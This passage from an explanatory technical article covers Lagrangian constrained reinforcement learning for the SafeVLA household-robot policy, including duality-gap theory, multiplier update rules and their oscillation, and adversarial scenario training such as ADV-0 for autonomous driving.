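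Pooling in training also does not justify pooling in evaluation. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) accepts a single total as a good global summary but also proposes a separate count for each constraint. The equipment figure is known only because Zhang and colleagues published those separate counts.

Even if each hazard had its own limit, that limit would still apply to a sum over the episode. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a robot can break a constraint at particular steps while its total stays below the threshold. Preventing this requires a constraint, and therefore a multiplier, for every state. A continuous space has infinitely many states, so a network has to learn the multiplier as a function of the state.

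### Does the order of min and max matter?

In the min-max problem the policy comes first and the multiplier responds. Training tends to work the other way round. The multiplier changes slowly, and the policy adapts to its current value. In effect the algorithm solves the dual problem, which swaps the order:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_{\theta}\; L(\theta, \lambda).$$

The dual is attractive in practice because it has only as many unknowns as there are constraints (one, in SafeVLA), and any local maximum of its objective in $\lambda$ is also a global maximum. For a fixed multiplier, the inner minimisation is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. But the dual value can be lower than the min-max value, though never higher, and the difference is called the duality gap. If there is a gap, the multiplier that solves the dual is the solution to a problem with a different optimal value.

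In the cup errand, a gap appears if the robot must always use the same behaviour. The min-max value is then −0.8, from going around the stove. The dual value is found by taking the lowest entry in each middle column of the first table and choosing the multiplier that makes it as high as possible. That multiplier is 0.25, where squeezing past and going around tie at −0.825, so the gap is 0.025. If the robot can instead squeeze past on a random quarter of errands, the mixture that uses up the limit exactly, the min-max value is also −0.825 and there is no gap.

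Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that this works in general if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). SafeVLA's setting should meet both conditions. A step can incur only a few units of cost, and a robot that stands still should violate nothing, so its cost should be below any positive limit. A limit of zero would fail Slater's condition, because no policy can have a negative cost.

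The proof replaces the policy with its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that the robot spends in each combination of state and action:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Return and cost depend on the policy's parameters in a complicated way, but both are weighted sums of the occupation measure $\rho$. Any mixture of two occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy, so the achievable pairs of return and cost form a convex set. A convex set has no dents, and a gap can arise only from a dent. In the errand, the mixed behaviour fills the dent between the two routes.

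Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) proved in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* that the duality gap is also zero for deterministic policies if states and actions are continuous and no single state has positive probability. This is useful because a household robot that chooses at random between a careful route and a risky one may sound unappealing. Under these conditions, variation in the surroundings can replace the random choice. For example, the robot could take the risky route in a certain quarter of kitchens and the careful route in all others.

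The theorem does not extend to a maximum over scenarios. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that must meet their limits under the worst of a set of possible environments. It gives an example with two states, two actions and one uncertain probability where the duality gap is positive. They note that an algorithm that alternates between policy and multiplier may still find a good policy in this setting, but the zero-gap argument is no longer a reason to expect it. Their method does not use multipliers.

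### What changes with a neural network

Zero gap holds when the policy can be any rule at all, and a network can represent only some rules. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss. Suppose that for every possible policy there is a setting of the network whose action probabilities differ from it by at most $\epsilon$ in total, in every state. The dual value for the network then differs from the true optimum by at most

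$$\big( B_0 + B\, \lVert \lambda^\star \rVert_1 \big)\, \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ are the largest possible reward and cost in a single step, and $\lVert \lambda^\star \rVert_1$ is the sum of the best multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. They conclude that there is almost no price to pay for using a network.

That is true as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, but the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is large for long tasks. SafeVLA trains with $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the factor 100. In the cup errand, with a reward of 1 for success, the bound on the gap would be at least 1 for a network accurate to $\epsilon = 0.01$. The return cannot exceed 1, so this bound rules out nothing. The real gap may be far smaller. Paternain and colleagues measured the gap in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal over one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99%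 probability. The gap vanished with exact optimisation and grew as they made the policy coarser, and the coarsest policies never learned the task.

They also concede that most networks in use are not universal in the required sense, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. This limitation matters less for SafeVLA than for many robot policies, because SafeVLA chooses among 20 discrete actions and can give each one its own probability.

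SafeVLA departs further from the theorem's assumption that the policy knows the full state, because its policy has only camera images and a memory of up to 100 steps. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses constrained learning from a history of limited length. To be sure the policy meets the real limit, the engineer has to train it against a stricter one, with a margin that depends on the length of the history. The loss in return shrinks towards zero as the history grows. Zhang and colleagues describe no such margin.

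### The best multiplier may not pick out a safe policy

Even when the gap is exactly zero, solving the min-max problem may not produce a policy that meets the safety limit, because the theorem only equates two values. In the cup errand, the best multiplier is 0.25. With that multiplier, squeezing past the pan, going around the stove, and every mixture of the two score the same. Always squeezing past has a cost of 0.5, which exceeds the limit of 0.2, but an algorithm that has found the best multiplier could return that policy and still be correct about the minimum.

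Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every optimal policy is among the best at the optimal multiplier, but that policies that aren't optimal can be too. Their example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a region between them. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the middle as often as it can, which is half the time. If one multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other, the best policy stays in the corresponding region forever. At the optimal values, both 1, every region is worth the same and all policies tie, so the multipliers don't determine which policy the robot should follow.

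Ties between policies are expected to be common. With fixed weights, one of the best policies is always deterministic, but a constrained problem often needs a random policy. Both can be true only if several policies tie for best.

In training, a tie tends to show up as oscillation. When the multiplier rises slightly above the critical value, the policy becomes careful. Cost then drops below the limit, the multiplier falls, and the policy becomes careless again. The average over the whole run meets the limit, but the policy at any given moment may not, so an engineer cannot stop training at an arbitrary step and trust the result. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multiplier an input to the policy and update it while the robot works. In a home, the robot would become more careful after a series of accidents and less careful after a quiet period. This meets the limit in the long run, though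 a household might object to the robot becoming less careful.

Another remedy is to store every policy from the training run and draw one at random for use. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that most guarantees for this family of algorithms apply only to such a mixture, and that any single policy in it may violate the limits badly. They prove guarantees for the final policy instead, by adding a small bonus for randomness (entropy) that breaks the tie. In the cup errand, treated as a single choice between routes, an entropy bonus with weight 0.01 moves the best multiplier from 0.25 to about 0.277. At that value, the only optimal policy squeezes past on a quarter of errands. The proofs cover policies stored as tables or built on fixed features, not deep networks, and SafeVLA's training sets the entropy weight to zero.

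Whether SafeVLA's final policy meets its limit must therefore be measured, and the measurements are favourable. At an exact solution, if the multiplier is above zero, the cost equals the limit. Zhang and colleagues report that on the object-finding task, the cost settled somewhat below the limit while the multiplier was still adjusting, so training stopped before reaching an exact solution. In the test houses, SafeVLA's average cost was below 20% of FLaRe's on all three tasks.

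## The training loop, step by step

SafeVLA's training starts from SPOC, which has already learned the tasks by imitation, and repeats a short cycle thousands of times. The robot acts in simulated houses while the system counts violations. The system then adjusts the policy slightly towards more reward and fewer violations, and raises the multiplier if the violation count is above the limit or lowers it if the count is below.

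### Running the policy and scoring its actions

Zhang and colleagues run 32 simulated robots at once, each contributing 128 steps to a batch of 4,096 steps. An episode can last 600 steps, so a batch often ends before a robot has finished its task. At every step, the simulator records the observation, action and reward, and the safety predicates determine the cost.

These records don't show which actions mattered. A successful fetch follows from hundreds of movements, most of them unremarkable. Training therefore estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome is than the policy's average from the same situation:

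$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot first takes action $a$. The cost advantage is calculated the same way, but a positive value is bad. Suppose the robot stands at the kitchen door with an expected return of 0.50 and 0.4 expected violations still to come. If turning towards the stove changes these to 0.55 and 0.7, the turn has a reward advantage of 0.05 and a cost advantage of 0.3.

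Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so a network called a critic learns to predict it. The prediction error at a single step is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and the estimated advantage adds up the errors that follow an action, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (0.99 \times 0.95)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

SafeVLA's discount factor and a second factor that reduces noise together make each further step into the future count about 6% less. When the robot bumps the table at step 60 and the glass lands at step 63, the bump receives 83% of the prediction error from the crash, and the harmless movement at step 62 receives 94%.

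The cost advantage follows the same formula, with costs and a cost critic in place of rewards and a reward critic. Keeping the critics separate helps because a single critic that predicted reward and weighted cost together would be out of date every time the multiplier changed (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*).

### The policy step

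SafeVLA changes the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The basic idea is to make actions with a positive advantage more likely. But the advantages describe the policy that collected the batch, and they become unreliable once the policy has changed much. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $q_t(\theta)$ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and maximises

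$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(q_t \hat{A}_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(q_t,\, 0.9,\, 1.1)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

where "clip" replaces values outside the range with the nearest end of it. Making a good action more likely raises this score until the action is 10% likelier than before, and after that there is nothing more to gain. The same holds for making a bad action 10% less likely. SafeVLA makes four passes over each batch, then discards it and collects a new one with the updated policy.

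The full loss combines a reward term and a cost term:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\min(q_t \hat{A}^r_t, \operatorname{clip}(q_t)\hat{A}^r_t)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\min(q_t \hat{A}^c_t, \operatorname{clip}(q_t)\hat{A}^c_t)\big].$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$, a step taken from Stooke and colleagues, makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. Without it, a large multiplier $\lambda$ would produce very large steps and destabilise learning.

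For the robot at the kitchen door, turning towards the stove adds 0.05 in reward and 0.3 in violations, so the two cancel out at a multiplier of about 0.17. Training makes the turn more likely when the multiplier is below that value and less likely when it is above.

As printed, the cost term clips with a minimum. A cautious bound would use a maximum, as *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) does. With the minimum, the cost term stops discouraging a costly action once its probability has risen by more than 10%. If the ratios stay close to 1 over four passes, the difference will be slight.

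### The multiplier step

After the policy step, the multiplier changes by a step size $\alpha$ times the measured cost minus the limit:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\theta_k) - b)\big).$$

SafeVLA's printed rule leaves out the floor that keeps the multiplier from falling below zero. Stooke and colleagues include it, as does *Lagrangian Methods*, OmniSafe's guide to the software framework that SafeVLA uses. The floor is necessary because the multiplier starts at 0.001, so a single early measurement just 0.1 below the limit would make it negative, and the policy would then be rewarded for violations.

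For finding an object, the cost limit is 2.32, which is 20% of 11.6, the cost at which the reward-only FLaRe settled. SPOC's cost is about 13.5, and SafeVLA's step size is 0.035. In the table, the first measured cost is SPOC's, and the later ones are invented and fall much faster than in real training.

| Update | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | New $\lambda$ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
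|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 11.18 | 0.392 | 0.718 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 8.68 | 0.696 | 0.590 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 5.68 | 0.895 | 0.528 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 2.68 | 0.989 | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.68 | 1.013 | 0.497 | 0.503 |
| 6 | 2.0 | −0.32 | 1.001 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 1.5 | −0.82 | 0.973 | 0.507 | 0.493 |

Training begins with almost no weight on cost, and a single update raises that weight to 28%. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even while the cost is falling steeply, and it peaks just before the cost crosses the limit. The multiplier then falls much more slowly than it rose. Cost can't go below zero, so one update can lower the multiplier by at most 0.035 × 2.32, or about 0.08, roughly a fifth of the first increase.

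The table follows the printed rule and is only illustrative, because software may update the multiplier differently. In OmniSafe, the user chooses the optimiser for the multiplier. *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for another library, SafePO, uses the Adam optimiser with the same starting value (0.001) and rate (0.035) as SafeVLA. Adam divides each change by a running estimate of its usual size, so the first update would add 0.035 however large the excess. After one update, the multiplier would be 0.036 instead of 0.392, and the weight on cost would be about 3%.

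Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right multiplier 10 times larger. To get the same training behaviour, an engineer would also have to multiply the multiplier's starting value and step size by 10. Whether a step size of 0.035 is fast or slow therefore depends on the scale of the reward.

### SafeVLA's training runs

Zhang and colleagues trained on 8 Nvidia H100 processors, with four simulated environments on each. They ran 15 million steps each for finding an object and picking one up, and 25 million for the combined fetch task. At 4,096 steps per batch, that is about 3,700 policy updates for each of the first two tasks and 6,100 for the fetch task.

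On the object-finding task, the cost usually fell below the limit within about 1 million steps, or 7% of the run, and then remained stable. The success rate rose quickly over the same period and more slowly afterwards. The multiplier rose fast at first but took much longer to settle. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the continuing need to balance cost against task performance, which was still improving.

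A million steps is about 240 batches, so the actual multiplier probably rose well above the values in the table. If it changed after every batch, an average excess of only 2 would add about 17 to the multiplier under the printed rule, which would put 94% of the weight on cost. Adam would add about 8 over the same period.

Each cost measurement is also noisy. A batch contains the equivalent of only seven full-length episodes, so a robot that gets stuck in a corner in one of them can raise the average considerably. Zhang and colleagues found that larger batches helped learning and suggest using more processors.

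### Why the multiplier reacts late

Someone adjusting an unfamiliar shower may keep turning the tap towards hot for as long as the water is cold. By the time the water is right, the tap has gone too far, and the water becomes scalding. The plain multiplier rule has the same weakness. Apart from the floor at zero, it adds up all past excesses:

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_0 + \alpha \sum_{j<k} \big(J_C(\theta_j) - b\big).$$

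Control engineers call this integral control. Stooke and colleagues identified it as the source of the oscillation that is common in safe reinforcement learning.

A simplified version of their analysis shows how the swings arise. Let $x$ be the cost minus the limit, and let $\lambda^\star$ be the multiplier at which the cost stays constant. Suppose that the policy becomes more careful at a rate proportional to how far the multiplier is above $\lambda^\star$, with constant $k$. Then

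$$\dot{x} = -k(\lambda - \lambda^\star), \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ddot{x} + \alpha k\, x = 0,$$

where a dot means a rate of change over training. This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The cost swings around the limit forever, and the multiplier follows a quarter of a cycle behind. When the cost is at its highest, the multiplier is only halfway up, and when the multiplier is at its highest, the cost is already back at the limit and still falling.

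The full analysis also includes a friction term, which depends on the curvature of reward and cost as functions of the policy's parameters. With enough friction, the oscillations die out. Stooke and colleagues still saw oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most of the environments they tried in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards.

A larger step size for the multiplier makes the swings shorter and smaller. In their experiments, however, a very fast multiplier jumped between extremes, so the policy hardly learned the task during some updates and the final return was lower. A slow multiplier has better theoretical support because the usual convergence proofs require it to change more slowly than the policy, but the policy may then go through many unsafe versions before the penalty takes full effect.

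### Ways to correct sooner

Stooke and colleagues kept the sum of past excesses and added two terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\, x + K_I \textstyle\sum x + K_D \max(0, \Delta x)\big),$$

where $\Delta x$ is the latest change in cost. This is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. The proportional term responds to the current excess, so it disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit. In the spring equation it supplies the missing friction:

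$$\ddot{x} + k K_P\, \dot{x} + k K_I\, x = 0.$$

The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit.

On a task where a simulated four-legged robot presses buttons, the proportional term removed the oscillation at four cost limits while the return stayed good. Across four environments, the term reduced the total excess cost during training over a wide range of step sizes. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

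Later results are more mixed. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* objects that PID control adds settings to tune and often does no better than the plain rule. Belouadah and colleagues compared PID with the plain rule, each combined with PPO. PID had the higher average return on all five tasks where a robot had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Its return was far lower on all four tasks where a robot had to reach a target without entering unsafe areas, for example 6.4 compared with 21.8 on the simplest of them. SafeVLA's houses have more in common with these navigation tasks than with the speed-limit tasks.

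Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, go further in the same direction. Two of them also worked on SafeVLA. Their method, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), makes two changes. It replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit. If the cost starts out steady, the target at time $t$ is

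$$r(t) = b + (x_0 - b)(1 + c\,t)\,e^{-c\,t},$$

with $x_0$ for the starting cost and $c$ for the speed of tightening. Applied to SafeVLA's numbers with $c = 0.1$ per update, the target would be 13.5 at the start, 10.5 after 10 updates and 2.8 after 50. The multiplier would respond to the gap between cost and target, so it would not jump at the first update. ADRC also runs an observer, a small calculation that estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or the policy's pursuit of reward, and corrects for that drift.

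When a simulated racing car was trained with PPO to reach goals, the cost was above the limit during 81% of training under the plain rule, 72% under PID and 47% under ADRC. The results varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. In a separate comparison on the same task, the full method was over the limit 33% of the time, compared with 65% without the moving target and 54% without the observer.

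The paper reports reductions of up to 74% in the rate of violations and 67% in average cost, but these are best cases. With two other learning algorithms on the racing-car task, ADRC improved on the plain rule by only 3 or 4 percentage points. Some fully trained policies were also safer with ADRC. On a swimming task with PPO, the trained policy exceeded the limit 14% of the time with ADRC and 28% with PID, at nearly the same reward.

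An augmented Lagrangian instead adds a penalty on the square of the excess. The policy step then uses the weight

$$\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(J_C - b)\big)$$

in place of $\lambda$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With SafeVLA's starting numbers and $\beta = 0.1$, this weight would be 1.12 before the multiplier had changed at all. The extra term works much like the proportional term in PID.

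The main advantage of this approach is that its guarantee covers the final policy, not just a mixture of policies. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the final policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return and of satisfying the limits after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, if each round's policy problem is solved accurately enough. For policies stored as tables or built on fixed features, the total work grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the error takes up to 64 times as many gradient calculations.

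In a small grid world, the plain method kept oscillating, while the proposed method converged smoothly. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks on larger control tasks, but there the proposed method performed about as well as established methods, including the plain method with PPO.

CSPO, short for constraint-sensitive policy optimization, adjusts the correction to how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy. If a small change in the policy's parameters alters the cost a great deal, a strong correction will overshoot, and if the cost barely responds, a weak one will achieve little. Belouadah and colleagues therefore divide the extra weight by the squared steepness of the cost:

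$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \kappa\, \frac{\max(0,\, J_C - b)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta J_C \rVert^2},$$

where $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the excess a step tries to remove. The correction is zero whenever the cost is within the limit, so it leaves the solution of the original problem unchanged.

After exceeding the limit on the simplest navigation task, a policy trained with CSPO needed 3.1 rounds of training on average to get back under it, compared with 6.5 for PID and 7.1 for the plain rule. CSPO was the fastest on six of the nine tasks, and an augmented Lagrangian method on the other three. But quick recovery did not always mean fewer violations. On one button-pressing task, CSPO went over the limit 104 times per run on average, compared with 83 for the plain rule.

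Belouadah and colleagues also varied the multiplier's starting value and step size. CSPO reached similar final returns from any starting value between 0.001 and 0.05, but became overcautious when started at 0.1. The plain rule was more sensitive. High starting values often led to overcautious policies, and low ones could bring long periods of violation or oscillation. OmniSafe gives its users a similar warning, and *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) also calls the choice of multiplier crucial. SafeVLA starts at 0.001, the low end of CSPO's range, and its cost still came under control early in the run.

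### PID and augmented variants of SafeVLA

Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA with two of these alternatives. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, then the average cumulative cost. The limits for picking up and fetching are 20% of FLaRe's cost in the test houses.

| Multiplier method | Find an object | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | 0.865 / 1.85 | 0.928 / 0.37 | 0.637 / 8.08 |
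| PID | 0.859 / 1.64 | 0.862 / 2.27 | 0.635 / 8.29 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.849 / 3.33 | 0.928 / 1.65 | 0.673 / 7.99 |
| Cost limit | 2.32 | 1.42 | 8.67 |

Only the plain rule stays within the limit on all three tasks. PID exceeds it on picking up, and the augmented Lagrangian exceeds it on both finding and picking up. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. On the object-finding task, the success rates of PID and the plain rule are about one episode apart out of 200, and the augmented Lagrangian's lead on fetching is about six episodes out of 172. The differences in cost on the pick-up task are larger, with PID's cost six times that of the plain rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that PID and the augmented Lagrangian can be integrated into their framework. Both methods have extra settings, so better tuning might improve their results.

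The remedies were also designed mainly to prevent violations during training, while this table reports results for finished policies. SafeVLA trains entirely in simulation, where collisions do no real damage, and its safety cost was already stable under the plain rule. A faster multiplier would matter more for a robot that learns in a real kitchen, where exceeding the cost limit during training means real collisions.

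## Training against an adversary that searches for the worst scenario

SafeVLA's multiplier changes the penalty for an accident but not the scenes in which the robot trains. In a stricter kind of min-max training, the maximising side chooses the scene. In the cup errand, an adversary could slide a glass towards the edge of the table or turn the pan handle into the robot's path, and the policy would then train in the altered kitchen. RedVLA's search makes similar changes to scenes, but it tests a finished policy that doesn't learn from them.

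### Two policies in one game

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea the form that later work builds on. They trained two policies together. The protagonist controls a simulated robot, and the adversary pushes on chosen points of its body, such as the feet of a walking robot. Whatever reward the protagonist receives at a step, the adversary receives the negative of it, which makes the game zero-sum:

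$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t, d_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ and $\nu$ are the policies of the protagonist and the adversary, and $a_t$ and $d_t$ are their actions. The max and min have swapped places because the formula counts reward instead of cost.

The protagonist learns for a number of rounds while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary learns while the protagonist stays fixed, and the cycle repeats. If the adversary never changed, the protagonist could learn to resist only that adversary's particular pushes.

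The adversary's pushes stand in for the simulator's errors. If a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the effect resembles an extra force against the robot's feet. The engineer sets the maximum force. A maximum of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, while one that is too high lets the adversary stop any robot from doing its task, which makes learning unstable.

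Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with different random starting points on each of five simulated tasks. Even in tests without an adversary, the adversarially trained policies earned a higher average reward than ordinarily trained ones on four tasks and about the same on the fifth. The best single policies gained 7% to 8% on two tasks and lost about 1% on two others. When the researchers changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction after training, the adversarially trained policies kept more of their reward.

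The adversary learned some subtle attacks. In one task, a moving cart had to keep a pole upright. When the cart was already moving fast, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, which forced the cart to speed up and risk running off the track. The cart could have countered a push the other way more easily, by slowing down.

None of these tasks had a separate safety cost. The adversary only tries to lower the reward, and the basic reward for fetching the cup does not change if a glass breaks. The engineer therefore first has to add a penalty for that harm to the reward.

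Researchers still use this game as a starting point, for instance in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026).

### How ADV-0 chooses its attacks

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies this approach to autonomous driving. Its method, ADV-0, trains a driving policy on nine-second recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, replayed in a simulator. The attacker takes over one other vehicle and chooses its path. The policy receives reward for progress and speed, plus 10 for reaching the destination, and loses 10 for a collision or for leaving the road. These penalties make harm part of the reward, and the objective has the same max-min form as before.

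The attacker looks for paths that lower the driver's return but still resemble real traffic. Let $Y$ be a path, $p(Y)$ its probability under a model of real traffic, and $J(Y)$ the driver's expected return when the other vehicle follows it. The attacker chooses a distribution $q$ over paths that solves

$$\min_q\; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q}\big[J(Y)\big] + T\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p).$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $q$ departs from real traffic, and the temperature $T$ sets how much that departure matters. The solution is

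$$q^\star(Y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(Y)\, e^{-J(Y)/T},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rewrite the objective as $T\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, q^\star) - T \log Z$. The second part doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero when $q = q^\star$ and positive otherwise. In words, the best attack is realistic traffic, reweighted by how badly the driver does in it.

Suppose there are three equally likely scenarios, in which the driver's returns are 10, 6 and 2. The table gives the attacker's weights.

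| | Return 10 | Return 6 | Return 2 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6.0 |
| $T = 4$ | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| $T = 1$ | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2.1 |

At a temperature of 4, the driver mostly practises the worst scenario but still encounters the others. At 1, it practises the worst scenario almost exclusively. As the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes a pure worst-case search among the scenarios that can occur.

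In ADV-0's experiments, a temperature of 0.1 worked best. Temperatures near zero produced worse drivers, probably because the attacks were too strong for them early in training, and at a temperature of 5 the attacks were too mild to expose weaknesses consistently. These values depend on the scale of the returns, since multiplying every return by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10. The driver's returns in the experiments are mostly between 30 and 55. On that scale, a temperature of 0.1 would make a path about 22,000 times more likely to be chosen than one that gives the driver a return one point higher. Either the software rescales the returns before sampling, or it picks very nearly the worst path every time.

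The attacker can't score every possible path, so a traffic model trained on the recordings proposes 32. To avoid running the simulator 32 times, a simple calculation compares each path with the driver's last five trajectories in the same scene, checking for overlaps and measuring progress along the route. To test the calculation, the researchers ran the simulator on 12,800 combinations of driver and attack, and found that the calculation had ranked 80% of clearly different pairs correctly. The driver's return was 29.9 against attacks picked by the calculation, 27.6 against attacks picked by full simulation, and 43.2 against randomly chosen paths.

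Targeting the return also exposes failures that a search for collisions misses. Attacks chosen only to cause collisions led to a crash in 57% of scenes, compared with 51% for ADV-0's attacks. But ADV-0's attacks caused other failures, such as leaving the intended route or stalling at a junction, in 21% of scenes, compared with 8% for the collision-only attacks.

### Why a fixed set of hazards goes stale

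Scenes that are hard for an untrained policy become easy as it learns. Its remaining failures occur in unusual situations, which a fixed set of scenes rarely or never includes. SafeVLA, for instance, trains on a fixed distribution of houses, so a policy late in training may spend nearly all its practice in houses it already handles.

Reweighting helps only if the traffic model proposes the troublesome paths in the first place. ADV-0 therefore also retrains the model, after every five updates of the driver. The method is an adaptation of direct preference optimisation, which developers use to train chat models on pairs of better and worse answers. Here each pair consists of two paths in the same scene, and the "better" one, $Y_w$, leaves the current driver with the lower return. Training minimises

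$$-\log \sigma\!\left( T \left[ \log \frac{G_\psi(Y_w)}{G_0(Y_w)} - \log \frac{G_\psi(Y_l)}{G_0(Y_l)} \right] \right),$$

where $Y_l$ is the less damaging path, $G_\psi$ is the attacker's model, $G_0$ is the original traffic model, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the attacker's model raises the probability of the damaging path relative to the other. The troublesome constant $Z$ is the same for both paths and cancels out, so nobody has to calculate it. The method uses only pairs with clearly different returns and paths more than two metres apart, which reduces noise and keeps the attacks varied.

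The retrained model produced more unusual situations. The share of attacks in rare categories rose from 14% to 25%, and the share with a critically short time to collision rose from 54% to 69%. As the driver improved, the attacks also became less likely under the model of normal traffic.

One experiment directly tests the argument for adaptation. It uses an attacker trained only on preferences from the initial driver, with the same training budget as ADV-0's attacker, and keeps it fixed for a million steps of driver training. Across five test conditions, drivers trained against the fixed attacker crashed in 37.8% of scenes, compared with 25.5% for those trained against the updated attacker and 34.4% for those trained without one. The first group did complete more of their routes than drivers trained without an attacker. The experiment used one learning algorithm and averaged five runs, so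 it is good evidence for updating the attacker but weaker evidence that a fixed one is worse than none.

### What the driving experiments found

The main comparison covers six reinforcement learning algorithms, each trained five times on 400 scenes. The researchers tested the resulting drivers on 100 new scenes, first with the recorded traffic and then with four kinds of attacker. CAT, an earlier method, chooses attacks by the probability of a collision and doesn't retrain its traffic model. The heuristic attacker follows hand-written rules for manoeuvres such as cutting in.

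| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crashes, all five conditions | Route completed, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 69.2% | 32.0% | 64.4% |
| Heuristic attacker | 20.1% | 68.2% | 28.7% | 65.0% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 72.0% | 27.9% | 67.6% |
| ADV-0 without retrained attacker | 16.7% | 71.9% | 25.8% | 68.3% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 74.2% | 24.0% | 71.0% |

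In recorded traffic, ADV-0's drivers crashed less and got further than drivers trained only on that traffic, so training for robustness did not worsen their ordinary performance. The gap between ADV-0 and CAT in recorded traffic is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. All the crash rates are very high compared with real driving, partly because the other vehicles replay a recording and don't brake for the driver.

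To test unseen rare events, the researchers collected another 500 real scenes with features such as a time to collision below 0.4 seconds, very hard braking or an unusual pattern of movement. When surrounding vehicles could react, ADV-0's drivers had a near miss in 63% of scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recorded traffic alone. They spent 34% of the time in situations where only braking harder than 6 m/s² would have avoided a collision, compared with 45% and 70%. These results favour ADV-0, but a near miss counts only if no collision follows, so a driver could lower its near-miss rate by crashing. The results for these scenes don't include crash rates, but ADV-0's average time to collision was longer (0.99 seconds, compared with 0.59 for recorded traffic alone), so crashes are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

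The researchers used ADV-0 to fine-tune two existing motion planners, which output a path instead of steering commands. Crash rates across the five conditions fell from 35.7% to 26.3% for one planner and from 39.6% to 30.5% for the other. Both planners lost a little speed. Their penalties for deviating from a target speed of 10 m/s grew by 19% and 8%, which the researchers attribute to more cautious driving, but both made more progress along their routes.

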